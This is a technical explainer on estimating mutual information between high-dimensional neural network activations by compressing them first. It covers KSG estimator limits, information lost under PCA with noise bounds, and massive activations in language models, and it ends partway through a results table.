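# Estimating mutual information from compressed neural network activations

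## Mutual information, long activation vectors and the two-step estimate

Mutual information measures how much knowing one random variable reduces uncertainty about another. It comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, and researchers in statistics, neuroscience and machine learning now use it as a general measure of dependence because it captures relationships of any shape, not just linear ones. In a neural network, the variables of interest are often activations. An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer produces for one input, and in a large model it can have thousands of coordinates. No method reliably estimates mutual information from samples of arbitrary vectors that long, so researchers often compress each vector to a few numbers and then estimate the mutual information between the compressed vectors.

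### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a discrete variable X is the uncertainty about its value, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x). With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and a fair coin has an entropy of exactly one bit. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Y is known. Mutual information is the difference:

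I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

Suppose a neuron is either on or off, half of all inputs are questions, and the neuron is on for 80% of questions and 20% of other inputs. It is on for half of all inputs, so its entropy is 1 bit. If we know whether the input is a question, the neuron's entropy falls to 0.72 bits, because in either case one state has probability 80% and the other 20%. The mutual information between the neuron's state and whether the input is a question is therefore 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits, or 0.19 nats.

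Mutual information is also the average of log [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]. The ratio compares how often a pair of values occurs with how often it would occur if the variables were independent. This form also applies to continuous variables, with probability densities in place of probabilities. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only if the two variables are independent.

A vector's mutual information with Y does not change when a coordinate is stretched, the vector is rotated, or any other smooth invertible map is applied. Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023), in *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, prove a version of this for maps from a short vector to a longer one. If the map is one-to-one, piecewise smooth and nowhere degenerate (apart from a set of probability zero), the long vector has exactly the same mutual information with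 Y as the short one, even if the short one has three coordinates and the long one has four thousand.

By the data processing inequality, I(f(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y) for every function f. Applying f to X therefore cannot add information about Y, but it can lose some if f is not one-to-one.

Researchers in two areas want to measure mutual information for activations. In the first, which grew out of the information bottleneck theory of deep learning, they plot how much information a layer T carries about the input, I(X;T), against how much it carries about the correct label, I(T;Y), at each stage of training. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) reviewed studies that disagreed about whether I(X;T) falls late in training and whether such a fall helps a network on new data. For *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) trained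 375 small networks, often saw the late fall, and found no consistent link to better performance. The second area is the natural abstraction project of the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. His *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021) suggested that all the information about a part of the world that matters far away fits into a relatively low-dimensional summary. *The Telephone Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) uses mutual information to measure how much information remains at a distance, and the data processing inequality to show that this amount cannot grow from one step to the next. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the current form of the idea, which requires that the separated parts be independent given the summary and that each part alone determine the summary. When a discrete summary meets both conditions exactly, the mutual information between two parts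 equals the entropy of the summary. Looking for such summaries inside a trained network would mean measuring mutual information between groups of activations, which are long vectors.

### Why direct estimation fails

Let X and Y have K coordinates in total. Suppose each coordinate ranges over an interval of length A, and the joint density changes noticeably over distances of about a. Learning the density without further assumptions requires samples in each of the (A/a)^K cells of side a. This number grows exponentially with K, which statisticians call the curse of dimensionality. With A/a = 10, two coordinates give a hundred cells and ten coordinates give ten billion. Using coarser cells doesn't help much, since even A/a = 2 gives about a trillion cells at K = 40.

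The failure is easy to see in networks with binary activations, where each cell is one possible on–off pattern. Nothnagel and Geiger drew 1,000 samples of D independent random bits and computed the entropy from the observed pattern frequencies. The true entropy grows in proportion to D, but the estimate began to fall short at about seven bits and then flattened at log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, because by then nearly every sample had a unique pattern. They judge that a test set of 10,000 images supports reliable estimates only for layers of up to about ten binary neurons.

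Estimates are no better for continuous data. *Approximating mutual information of high-dimensional variables using learned representations* (Gowri, Lun and colleagues, 2024) tests estimators on pairs of Gaussian vectors that share one bit through a single pair of correlated coordinates, while all the other coordinates are noise. With up to 10,000 samples, the most widely used nearest-neighbour estimator never came within 0.1 bits of the true value when each vector had 13 or more coordinates, and activation vectors have hundreds of times as many.

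Large mutual information creates a different problem. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) consider any procedure that computes a number B from N samples such that, for any distribution, B is no higher than the true mutual information with probability at least 99%. They prove that for N ≥ 50, again for any distribution, B is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 96%. For 5,000 samples, this limit is 22 nats, or 32 bits. Certifying 100 bits would take roughly 90 trillion samples.

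For discrete variables, mutual information cannot exceed entropy, so a safe lower bound on mutual information is also a safe lower bound on entropy. The proof starts with a distribution of very high entropy over an enormous number of outcomes. It keeps the most likely outcomes, as many as a fixed multiple of N², and replaces the rest with the same number of new, equally likely outcomes that have the same total probability as those they replace. The new distribution has so few outcomes that its entropy is at most about 2 ln N plus a constant. But N draws will almost never hit the same tail outcome twice in either distribution, so the pattern of repeats in the sample looks alike in both. A procedure that gives a safe lower bound for the new distribution must therefore also return a small number for the original. The limit also applies to continuous variables, because their mutual information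 is the highest value that any binning of them can reach.

This theorem does not involve dimension. It limits guarantees that hold for every distribution, so an estimate that assumes some structure in the data can still be accurate. McAllester and Stratos themselves propose an estimator without any guarantee, a difference of two estimated entropies, and report realistic values from it. An estimate from compressed activations also lacks such a guarantee, and it assumes that the dependence has few dimensions.

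### Deterministic layers and added noise

The mutual information between a network's input and one of its layers can be infinite, a problem that unlimited data would not solve. For example, if an input X is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and a single neuron computes T = tanh(X), then T determines X exactly. Dividing the range of X into m equal bins and the range of T into matching ones gives binned variables that share log₂ m bits, which is about 3.3 bits for ten bins and 10 bits for a thousand. This value grows without limit as the bins shrink, so the mutual information I(X;T) is infinite. Geiger gives the general result that, for a continuous input and a deterministic network, I(X;T) is infinite under many common activation functions, including tanh, the sigmoid and the leaky rectifier.

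One can instead treat the data set as the whole population, with each input equally likely. A deterministic layer then nearly always maps different inputs to different activations, so the mutual information is the logarithm of the number of inputs, at every layer and throughout training. For a data set of 4,096 inputs, that is 12 bits.

Early studies of training nevertheless reported mutual information that rose and fell. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, attributed these changes to the estimator. The studies had divided each neuron's range into bins, and the binned estimate drops when the activations of different inputs fall into the same bins. The estimate was tracking clustering, which is a real effect, but the true mutual information had not changed. Geiger also concludes that results from different estimators are not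 comparable, even when the axes of the plots have the same labels.

Goldfeld and colleagues propose adding independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation β to every hidden neuron and training the network with that noise. The noise removes the infinitely fine detail, which makes I(X;T) finite. The loss in performance can be small. On MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, their convolutional network made an average of 50 errors without noise, 51 with β = 0.1, 86 with β = 0.2 and 2,200 with β = 0.5.

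A finite value can still be uninformative. Bian and Bollt (2025), in *The problem of infinite information flow*, study the map that multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by a whole number d and keeps the fractional part. A larger d scrambles the input more, so the mutual information between input and output should ideally fall as d grows. With a uniform input and uniform noise of amplitude ε, it is ln(1/ε) for every d, so it depends only on the noise level. Binning input and output at a common width Δ does better in this example, giving ln(1/Δ) − ln d. Real layers are less extreme, and in noisy networks the mutual information does respond to clustering. But a value for a noisy layer means little without the noise level, and two layers are comparable only under noise chosen for a reason.

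The mutual information between activations and a class label is finite even without noise, because it cannot exceed the entropy of the label, which is 3.3 bits for ten equally frequent classes. Mutual information is also finite without noise when the activations are binary.

### Compressing first

The number of cells grows exponentially with K, so the obvious move is to make K small. The first step is to choose two encoders, functions that map long vectors to short ones, and apply them to get the codes Z = f(X) and W = g(Y), each perhaps a handful of numbers. The second step is to run an ordinary estimator on the pairs of codes and report the result as an estimate of I(X;Y). Butakov and colleagues use this method for the layers of noisy networks, and Gowri and colleagues use it for biological data. Neuroscientists who record from many neurons at once have the same problem, and *Mutual Information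 in High-Dimensional Neural Coding* (2026) lists estimation after dimensionality reduction among the field's existing strategies against the curse of dimensionality.

The argument for the two-step estimate is that mutual information does not change under invertible maps. Suppose the long vector X is a smooth one-to-one image of a short vector, so that the data lie on a curved surface in a space of thousands of dimensions. An encoder that recovers the short vector, up to any invertible distortion, then loses no information, and the estimator needs to fill only the cells of the short space. If X is such an image plus a little noise, the hope is that the noise carries no information about Y.

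The accuracy of the estimate depends on which numbers the encoder keeps and how many. The encoder can be a fixed projection or a trained network, and some methods train it jointly with a critic, a network that scores how likely two samples are to belong together. In the plain two-step version, the second step is most often the nearest-neighbour estimator described next.

### The KSG estimator

*Estimating Mutual Information* (Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, 2004) introduced the KSG method, named after the authors' initials. The method needs N sample pairs (x_i, y_i), a distance measure for the x values and one for the y values, and a small whole number k, often 3.

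1. For each sample i, compute its distance to every other sample j as the larger of the two separate distances, the one between x_i and x_j and the one between y_i and y_j.
2. Find the k-th nearest neighbour of sample i in this sense, and call its distance r.
3. Count the other samples whose x value lies strictly closer than r to x_i, whatever their y value. This is n_x. Count n_y in the same way.
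4. Average over all the samples:

I_KSG = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ⟨ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)⟩

Here ψ is the digamma function, which satisfies ψ(1) ≈ −0.577 and ψ(m+1) = ψ(m) + 1/m, and is close to ln m for large m. The angle brackets mean an average over samples, and the result is in nats.

The formula is easier to follow with plain logarithms in place of ψ. Each sample then contributes ln [kN / (n_x n_y)]. If X and Y were independent, a share n_x/N of the samples would lie within r in x and a share n_y/N within r in y, so about n_x n_y/N samples would lie within r in both. The actual number is k. The ratio therefore compares the observed density around a sample with the density expected under independence, and mutual information is defined as the average logarithm of this ratio. In the original formula with ψ, for N = 5,000 and k = 3, a sample contributes almost nothing if both counts are about 110.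 If both counts are 10, it contributes 4.7 nats, or 6.8 bits, because only a strong dependence could produce three shared neighbours when so few samples are close in either variable.

The digamma terms come from an exact result. Draw a box around a sample just large enough to reach its k-th neighbour, and let p be the probability that a new sample falls inside. The average of ln p is ψ(k) − ψ(N), whatever the distribution. Converting this probability to a density requires dividing by the volume of the box, which is valid only if the density is about constant inside it. Estimating H(X), H(Y) and H(X,Y) separately with the same k would give boxes of different sizes in the three spaces, and the errors would not cancel. Kraskov and colleagues instead fix r in the joint space and let the counts n_x and n_y vary, so they use one length scale throughout and the volumes cancel. In every test they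 ran with independent variables, the average estimate was zero within the statistical error. They conjecture, but do not prove, that it is zero whenever the variables are independent.

The estimator has a ceiling, which follows from the smallest counts that can occur. The k − 1 samples nearer than the k-th neighbour lie strictly within r in both x and y, so they enter both counts. The k-th neighbour itself lies at distance exactly r in one of the two variables and closer in the other, so it enters one count. One count is therefore at least k − 1 and the other at least k. Putting these minimum values into the formula gives

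I_KSG ≤ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ψ(k) − ψ(k+1) = ψ(N) − ψ(k+1)

*Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* (Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2014) derives the same limit for a second version of the method, which uses rectangles instead of squares. For N = 5,000 and k = 3, the estimate cannot exceed 8.52 − 1.26 = 7.26 nats, or about 10.5 bits, however strong the dependence. Because ψ(N) grows like ln N, ten times as many samples raise the limit by only 3.3 bits, and the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the mutual information being measured.

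Gao and colleagues illustrate the problem with a nearly deterministic pair of variables. Let X be uniform between 0 and 1, and let Y be X plus uniform noise of width η. As η shrinks, the mutual information approaches ln(1/η). At η = 0.0001 it is 9.2 nats, or 13.3 bits, which is too high to estimate from 5,000 samples. The estimates also become inaccurate well below the ceiling, because the samples lie along a thin diagonal strip. A square box around one of them is mostly empty, so the assumption of constant density inside the box fails. In their simulations, the number of samples needed for an error of 0.1 nats was well above the theoretical minimum and grew at the same exponential rate. Their correction fits a tilted rectangle to each neighbourhood, which works better when the relationship is a smooth function plus a little noise.

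This matters for activations because noise has to be added to them. With very little noise, a layer is a nearly deterministic function of its input, which KSG handles badly, and several code coordinates that each share three or four bits with their counterparts can together exceed the ceiling. Adding more noise brings the mutual information back into range but makes the network behave less like the original.

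### Compression gap and estimation error

Write Î for the number that the second step returns. Its distance from the quantity one wanted splits in two:

Î − I(X;Y) = [Î − I(Z;W)] − [I(X;Y) − I(Z;W)]

The estimation error is Î − I(Z;W), the difference between the estimate and the true mutual information of the codes. The compression gap is I(X;Y) − I(Z;W), the mutual information lost in encoding. More samples reduce the estimation error but, for fixed encoders, do not change the compression gap.

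For a code Z of X alone, with Y left as it is, the gap has an exact expression. The chain rule for mutual information states that

I(X,Z;Y) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y|Z)

where the last term is the information that X and Y still share when Z is already known, averaged over the values of Z. Now Z is a function of X, so the pair (X,Z) tells no more about Y than X does, and the left side is just I(X;Y). Hence

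I(X;Y) − I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y|Z)

Conditional mutual information is never negative, so this line also proves the data processing inequality. The gap is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given Z, which means that whatever the encoder dropped from X adds no information about Y once Z is known. Compressing Y to W as well adds a second loss by the same argument, and the total gap is I(X;Y|Z) + I(Z;Y|W). Gowri and colleagues write the loss from compressing Y alone, I(X;Y|W), as h(X|W) − h(X|Y), where h is the continuous counterpart of entropy. This difference is the extra uncertainty about X from seeing the code of Y instead of Y itself.

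Compression can remove all of the mutual information between X and Y. Let X consist of two fair coin flips, and let Y record whether they came up the same. X determines Y, so I(X;Y) is one bit. An encoder that keeps only the first flip preserves half the entropy of X but none of the mutual information, because Y is still equally likely to take either value once the first flip is known. Even a perfect estimator applied to the codes returns zero, just as it would if X and Y were unrelated, because nothing in the pairs of codes distinguishes the two cases.

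The true mutual information between the codes can therefore be too low but never too high. The reported number is still not guaranteed to be a lower bound, because the estimation error can have either sign. KSG estimates vary from sample to sample and tend to be too low when dependence is strong, and other estimators have different biases. The estimation error can also cancel the loss from compression. If the original variables share 3 bits, the codes share 2, and the estimate is 1 bit too high, the reported figure is correct by accident.

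Training an encoder on the same samples that the estimator later uses makes it especially easy to overestimate mutual information. Suppose X has 1,000 coordinates of pure noise, Y is a single number with no connection to X, and there are 500 samples. Requiring a weighted sum of the coordinates to equal Y on every sample gives 500 equations in 1,000 unknowns, which generally have a solution. An encoder that finds it produces a code identical to Y on all 500 samples, so KSG returns its maximum value even though the true mutual information is zero. This doesn't violate the data processing inequality, which applies to an encoder fixed in advance. On new samples, this encoder's output would be as unrelated to Y as X is.

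Gowri and colleagues guard against this by splitting the data at random. They train the encoders on one half of the samples and run KSG on the codes of the other half, where coincidences the encoders have memorised do not recur. Encoders trained without the other variable are much less prone to this error because they cannot pick out coincidences between the two. Halving the sample lowers the KSG ceiling by one bit, from about 10.5 to 9.5 bits when 5,000 samples become 2,500, and makes the estimate somewhat noisier, but these drawbacks are small compared with the error that splitting prevents. For language model activations, splitting by document is safer than splitting by token, because tokens from the same text resemble one another and a random split of tokens would put near-copies in both halves.

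## Compression by principal component analysis: what is guaranteed and what can be lost

Principal component analysis (PCA) is one of the oldest and most widely used ways to reduce a vector's dimension. It projects the data onto the few directions in which they vary most. PCA finds these directions from samples of the vector alone, so it doesn't account for how they relate to the other variable.

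### How PCA chooses directions

Let X have n coordinates, each with its mean subtracted, and let C be its covariance matrix, whose (i, j) entry is the average of XᵢXⱼ. The variance of X along a unit vector a is aᵀCa. The first principal component is the direction of largest variance. It is an eigenvector of C, a vector that C stretches without turning, and the variance along it is its eigenvalue λ₁. Each later component is the direction of largest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones, and the variances along them are the remaining eigenvalues λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_n. The encoder E returns the position of X along each of the first n′ components.

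When a decoder maps each code back to the original space, the average squared distance between X and its reconstruction is λ_{n′+1} + … + λ_n, the sum of the discarded variances. No other linear encoder and decoder with n′ numbers can make it smaller. PCA is therefore the best linear autoencoder under squared error, where an autoencoder is a network trained to compress its input into a short code and reconstruct the input from that code.

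The usual way to choose n′ is to keep just enough components to reach a preset share of the total variance, often 90 or 95%. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, describe this as common practice and call a 70% cut-off common "if subjective". Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026) also use this rule in *How Vision Becomes Language*, which studies how much the image and the question each contribute to the answers of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. Before estimating any information, they reduce the model's activations to the components that hold 95% of the variance, and they treat the loss as a controlled approximation.

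A limited sample can force researchers to keep a much smaller share of the variance. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) reduces images of handwritten digits from 784 pixels to ten components, which hold 48.8% of the variance, because its estimates become uninformative with many more components. With only two components, the networks classified fewer than half of the test images correctly, since some of the discarded directions help to tell the digits apart.

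The share of variance measures squared distance, and a code that preserves distances well can still lose everything about Y.

### Keeping 99% of the variance and none of the information

Butakov and colleagues prove that this loss has no upper limit. For any amount of mutual information, there are variables X and Y that share exactly that amount, and an optimal linear autoencoder whose code for X has no mutual information with Y. Their proof uses only three Gaussian variables.

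Let X consist of two independent coordinates, X₁ with variance 100 and X₂ with variance 1. Let Y have a correlation of 0.9 with X₂ and be independent of X₁. Two jointly Gaussian variables with correlation ρ share −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits, so

I(X;Y) = −½ log₂(1 − 0.81) = 1.2 bits

PCA with one component keeps X₁, which has 100/101 or 99% of the variance. But X₁ is independent of Y, so the code has 0 of the 1.2 bits. A higher correlation makes the loss as large as one likes. At ρ = 0.9999995, for instance, X and Y share 10 bits, and the code still has none of them. (The published proof uses ρ as the covariance of X₂ and Y, which leaves out a factor for the scale of X₂. The argument is correct if one reads it as a correlation.)

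Multiplying X₂ by 20 raises its variance to 400. The scaling is invertible, so X and Y still share 1.2 bits. PCA now keeps X₂ instead of X₁, and the code retains all 1.2 bits, although it holds only 80% of the variance. Ranking the two codes by their share of variance would therefore put the earlier, useless code ahead of this one.

The scale of a neuron can be just as arbitrary. A rectified linear neuron outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. If we multiply its incoming weights and bias by 20 and divide its outgoing weights by 20, the network computes the same function. But the neuron's variance becomes 400 times as large, so PCA may keep a neuron it would otherwise have discarded.

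Jolliffe and Cadima give the usual remedy for arbitrary units, which is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before applying PCA. The result no longer depends on the units, but it still doesn't depend on Y. In the example, both coordinates would have variance 1, so PCA would not favor either one. A method that uses both variables, such as canonical correlation analysis (CCA), would select X₂ at any scale, because CCA finds the most strongly correlated projections of X and Y.

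In *Relative Information Loss in the PCA* (2012), Bernhard Geiger and Gernot Kubin measure the fraction of a continuous vector's information that a function destroys. Reducing n coordinates to n′ destroys a fraction (n − n′)/n, whether by PCA or by simply dropping coordinates. Doing better requires some knowledge of which information is relevant. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, makes the same criticism of PCA on activations, where much of the relevant information depends on context and does not show up in the variance.

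A small reconstruction error does guarantee a small loss of information under an extra condition. *Neural Mutual Information Estimation with Vector Copulas* (2025) considers encoders and decoders that reproduce every value of X and Y to within a distance ξ, and assumes that log p(y|x) changes by at most L per unit of distance in x, and log p(x|y) by at most L per unit of distance in y. The lost information is then of order Lξ as ξ shrinks. If we shrink a discarded coordinate of X tenfold, its reconstruction error falls tenfold, but log p(y|x) becomes ten times as steep along it, so the product of error and steepness stays the same. A low reconstruction error is therefore reassuring only if we also know how sharply Y depends on small differences in X.

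### Noise limits the loss

Independent noise blurs such small differences, and this makes a guarantee possible. Let Z be Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every coordinate, independent of X and Y, like the noise that researchers add to a network to make mutual information finite. Let λ be the largest discarded variance of X. The compression gap, or loss, is then the mutual information of X+Z and Y minus that of the code E(X+Z) and Y. Butakov and colleagues prove that it is never negative and that

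loss ≤ (n − n′)/2 · log(1 + λ/σ²)

Let K be the coordinates of X+Z that PCA keeps and R those it discards. The compression gap is I(R;Y|K) = h(R|K) − h(R|K,Y), and the proof compares these two entropies.

1. The first entropy cannot be too high. Knowing K can only lower the entropy of R, and a Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given covariance. None of the n − n′ coordinates of R has a variance above λ + σ², so h(R|K) is at most (n − n′)/2 · log(2πe(λ + σ²)).
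2. The second entropy cannot be too low. Even someone who knew K, Y and the clean vector X would still not know the noise in R. So h(R|K,Y) is at least the entropy of that noise, (n − n′)/2 · log(2πeσ²).

Subtracting the second from the first gives the bound. The information in the discarded directions is therefore limited by how far their total variance exceeds the noise level.

In the example with variances 100 and 1, PCA discards X₂, so n − n′ = 1 and λ = 1. With σ² = 1, the noisy X shares 0.37 bits with Y and the code shares none, so the loss is 0.37 bits, and the bound is 0.5 bits. With σ² = 0.01, the loss is 1.17 bits and the bound is 3.33 bits. The bound grows without limit as the noise approaches zero, as it must if PCA can destroy any amount of information in noiseless data.

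At σ² = 1, the noise destroys about 0.8 of the 1.2 bits before PCA removes the rest, so the smaller PCA loss doesn't help someone interested in the original X. Because the bound covers only the loss from PCA, raising the noise until the bound is acceptable can just shift the loss from PCA to the noise.

The bound also weakens in proportion to the number of discarded directions. Suppose PCA discards 4,000 directions, each with 1% of the noise variance. The bound is then 2,000 · log₂ 1.01 = 28.7 bits, enough to single out one input among 400 million. If the other variable is a class label with ten values, the mutual information is at most 3.3 bits anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing. The noise variance would have to be about 29,000 times the largest discarded variance to bring the bound down to 0.1 bits.

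A loss this large can actually occur. If the clean discarded part of X is Gaussian with equal variance in all 4,000 directions, and Y is a copy of it, each direction contributes less than a hundredth of a bit, but the total loss is exactly 28.7 bits. The 95% rule would not necessarily prevent this. The discarded variances add up to 40σ², so if the kept components have a combined variance of 760σ², PCA has kept exactly 95% of the variance.

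When the discarded variances are unequal, a tighter bound is available. Geiger and Kubin (2012), in *Signal Enhancement as Minimization of Relevant Information Loss*, had derived one that uses every discarded variance instead of replacing them all with the largest:

loss ≤ ½ [log(1 + λ_{n′+1}/σ²) + … + log(1 + λ_n/σ²)]

The bound was stated for the information that X+Z carries about X itself. It also covers any Y that is related to X+Z only through X, because PCA cannot lose more information about such a Y than about X. The sum can be much smaller than the simpler bound. Suppose again that PCA discards 4,000 directions and the largest variance among them is 1% of the noise variance, but now the second is half as large as the first, the third a third as large, and so on. The simpler bound is still 28.7 bits, but the sum is only 0.06 bits. For a real layer, the guarantee depends mostly on how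 quickly the variances fall off.

The loss is zero if all the discarded variances of the clean vector are zero. Geiger and Kubin give an example with two independent sources and three sensors, each with Gaussian noise of variance 1. The first sensor records one source, the third records the other, and the second records their sum. Adding the first and third readings and subtracting the second cancels both sources and leaves only noise. This combination is the component with the smallest variance, so PCA can discard it and lose nothing about the sources.

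That result requires equal noise in all directions. In another of their examples, the first sensor records one source with noise of variance 1, the second records another source with noise of variance 2, and the third records only noise, with variance 3. Both sources have variance 1, so the sensors' variances are 2, 3 and 3. PCA with two components discards the first sensor, which has the clearest signal, and keeps the third, which has none. This can lose up to half a bit of information, whereas dropping the third sensor would lose none.

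An experimenter can make added noise equal in all directions. But activations also vary in ways unrelated to Y, and there is no reason to expect that variation to be equal in all directions. If it is largest in a few directions, PCA will keep those directions first.

### Estimating entropy after PCA

*High-Dimensional Smoothed Entropy Estimation via Dimensionality Reduction* (Greenewald, Kingsbury and Yu, 2023) presents an estimator for this noisy setting. It estimates the smoothed entropy h(X+Z), where X has D coordinates and Z is Gaussian noise of variance σ² in each. An earlier method places a Gaussian of variance σ² on each of n samples and computes the entropy of the resulting mixture. Its error shrinks like c^D/√n for some constant c, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially with D.

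1. Split 2n samples into two halves, and use the first to find the top d principal components.
2. Project the second half onto those components.
3. Place a Gaussian bump of variance σ² on each projected sample and compute the entropy of this d-dimensional mixture by random sampling.
4. Add (D − d)/2 · log(2πeσ²), the entropy of the noise in the discarded directions.

The last step assumes that X itself contributes nothing in the discarded directions. Since X can only add entropy there, the corrected value is too low or exactly right, apart from sampling error. (Butakov and colleagues point out that the published inequality behind this step omits the noise from the projected vector. The estimator itself includes it.)

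Greenewald and colleagues estimate the mutual information between two noisy vectors as h(X+Z₁) + h(Y+Z₂) − h(X+Z₁, Y+Z₂). For the joint entropy, they treat the pair as one vector with 2D coordinates and reduce it to 2d with a separate PCA. The corrections from step 4 then cancel, but the joint PCA may keep different directions from the other two. Suppose X has two independent Gaussian coordinates with variances 100 and 50, Y has two with variances 10 and 1, and X and Y are independent. With d = 1, the separate projections keep the first coordinate of X and the first of Y, but the joint projection keeps both coordinates of X. For σ² = 1 and unlimited samples, the estimate is ½ log₂(11/51) = −1.1 bits, although the true value is zero and mutual information is never negative. Computing the joint entropy from the pair of separate codes avoids this problem and makes the method an ordinary two-step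 estimate.

#### The error theorem

The main theorem bounds the average absolute error of the entropy estimate. In nats, it is at most

(1/σ²) · (3√(Dσ² + M) + 4√M) · (√L + 2M^{3/2}/(δ√n)) + B·c^d/√n

M is an upper limit on the average squared length of X, L is an upper limit on the sum of the discarded variances, and δ is half the gap between the last variance kept and the first one discarded. The constant B depends on σ and on how spread out X is.

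The long first term is the error from PCA. Its √L part does not shrink with more samples, because it comes from what even a perfectly estimated projection would discard. The part with δ comes from estimating the directions from only n samples. It becomes large if the d-th and (d+1)-th variances are nearly equal, because a different sample could then give a very different projection. The proof uses a continuity property of smoothed entropy. If X and its projection are close on average, their entropies differ only slightly once Gaussian noise is added to both. The root-mean-square distance between them is at most √L.

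The last term is the sampling error of the entropy estimate for the codes. It is exponential in d instead of D, which is the purpose of the method. It requires a small d and a sub-Gaussian X, whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's in any direction. The two halves of the data must also be independent, so that the samples in step 2 do not influence the choice of directions.

The theorem shows how the error scales, but its bound is far too large to certify an estimate. For the example with variances 100 and 1 and σ² = 1, the part of the bound that remains with unlimited samples is about 71 nats, while the actual error from discarding X₂ is 0.35 nats. More generally, if PCA keeps 95% of the total variance M, this part of the bound is over 1.5M/σ², which is more than 150 nats when M = 100σ². A mutual information estimate also combines several entropies, each with its own error.

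#### Synthetic tests in 100 dimensions

Greenewald and colleagues first tested the entropy estimator on Gaussian vectors with 100 independent coordinates. The first d had variance 1, and the other 100 − d had a smaller variance. The estimates converged quickly, but they needed more samples when d was larger or there was less noise. The variance of the remaining coordinates made little difference.

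However, this test compared the estimates with the true smoothed entropy of the projected vector, not that of all 100 coordinates. It therefore measures how well the method estimates the entropy of the codes, but not how much entropy is lost in compression. The loss can be large. With d = 5, a variance of 0.1 in each of the other 95 coordinates and σ² = 1, the discarded directions have 6.5 bits more entropy than the correction in step 4 assumes.

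Convergence was also rapid in tests on spirals drawn in two or three of the 100 coordinates, with Gaussian values in the others. A spiral in the plane is a curve, so one number specifies a position along it. But PCA can only project onto straight lines, and projecting onto any single line gives points on several turns of the spiral the same value. PCA therefore needs two components for a planar spiral, and would need many for a curve that bends through many dimensions.

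In the test closest to measuring mutual information, Greenewald and colleagues checked whether the method can tell dependent vectors from independent ones. X and Y each have 100 coordinates. In a dependent pair, both contain the same d-dimensional Gaussian signal W, mixed into each vector by its own random matrix. Each vector also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. They estimated the mutual information with σ = 1 and classified a pair as dependent if the estimate exceeded a threshold. They scored the method by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen dependent pair gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen independent one. Estimating after PCA scored much higher than estimating in all 100 dimensions.

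This design strongly favours PCA. The entries of the mixing matrices have variance 1, so the shared signal has a variance of about 100 along each of its d directions, against 0.0001 for the noise. The directions that carry the dependence therefore have about a million times more variance than the others. Suppose each vector also contained its own d-dimensional signal, unrelated to the other vector, orthogonal to the shared signal and ten times as large. PCA with d components would then keep only the unrelated signals, and the test would do no better than chance.

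## Variance and information in language model activations

Butakov and colleagues chose their three-variable example to make PCA fail, so it doesn't show whether real activations are similar. In the middle layers of many language models, the first principal component does resemble the example. Later components resemble it less consistently, and the information they keep depends on the text and on the choice of Y.

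A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes one long vector per token through a stack of layers, or blocks. Each block adds its output to the vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and all the activations discussed below come from it.

### One component with over 90% of the variance

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ran PCA on the activations of ten open models, using text from Wikipedia. In Pythia-160M, a small model with 12 layers and 768 coordinates, the first principal component holds 91 to 93% of the variance at each of layers 3 to 7. With random, untrained weights, it holds 4 to 5%, so the concentration comes from training. In the trained model, the share is 10% after the first layer and 64% after the last, then falls to 6% once the final normalisation rescales each token's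 vector.

At the middle layer, the first component alone passes the usual 95% variance threshold in five of the nine models for which the paper gives exact held-out shares: GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Applying the 95% rule to these five models' activations would reduce hundreds or thousands of coordinates to a single number.

The cause is a few tokens with extremely large values, known as massive activations. Early layers write these values into a few coordinates at certain positions, most often the first token of a text. The values are nearly the same for every text, and they attract attention from other tokens.

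A few tokens with very large activation vectors are enough to dominate PCA. In GPT-2, they make up 1.4% of tokens. Suppose the other tokens scatter around their mean with a total variance of 100, so that a typical one lies 10 units away, and the outliers all lie 500 units from that mean in one direction. The outliers then create a variance of 0.014 · 0.986 · 500² = 3,451 along that direction, or 97% of the total. But knowing whether a token is an outlier gives at most 0.11 bits of information about any other variable, because that is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" 1.4% of the time.

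Delisle and Tan also trained linear probes on four text classification tasks, two about sentiment, one about news topics and one about emotions. The table gives the average test accuracy for five of the models. The last two columns give the increase in the model's own prediction loss, in nats per token, when every token's first component is set to its overall average or to its average for that position in the text.

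| Model | Variance on first component | Accuracy, full vector | Accuracy, first component only | Accuracy, first component removed | Added loss, overall average | Added loss, position average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 80.0% | 38.2% | 80.0% | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 79.2% | 38.6% | 79.2% | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 86.4% | 38.4% | 86.4% | 2.01 | 0.00 |
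| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 86.2% | 38.7% | 86.3% | 5.87 | 1.86 |
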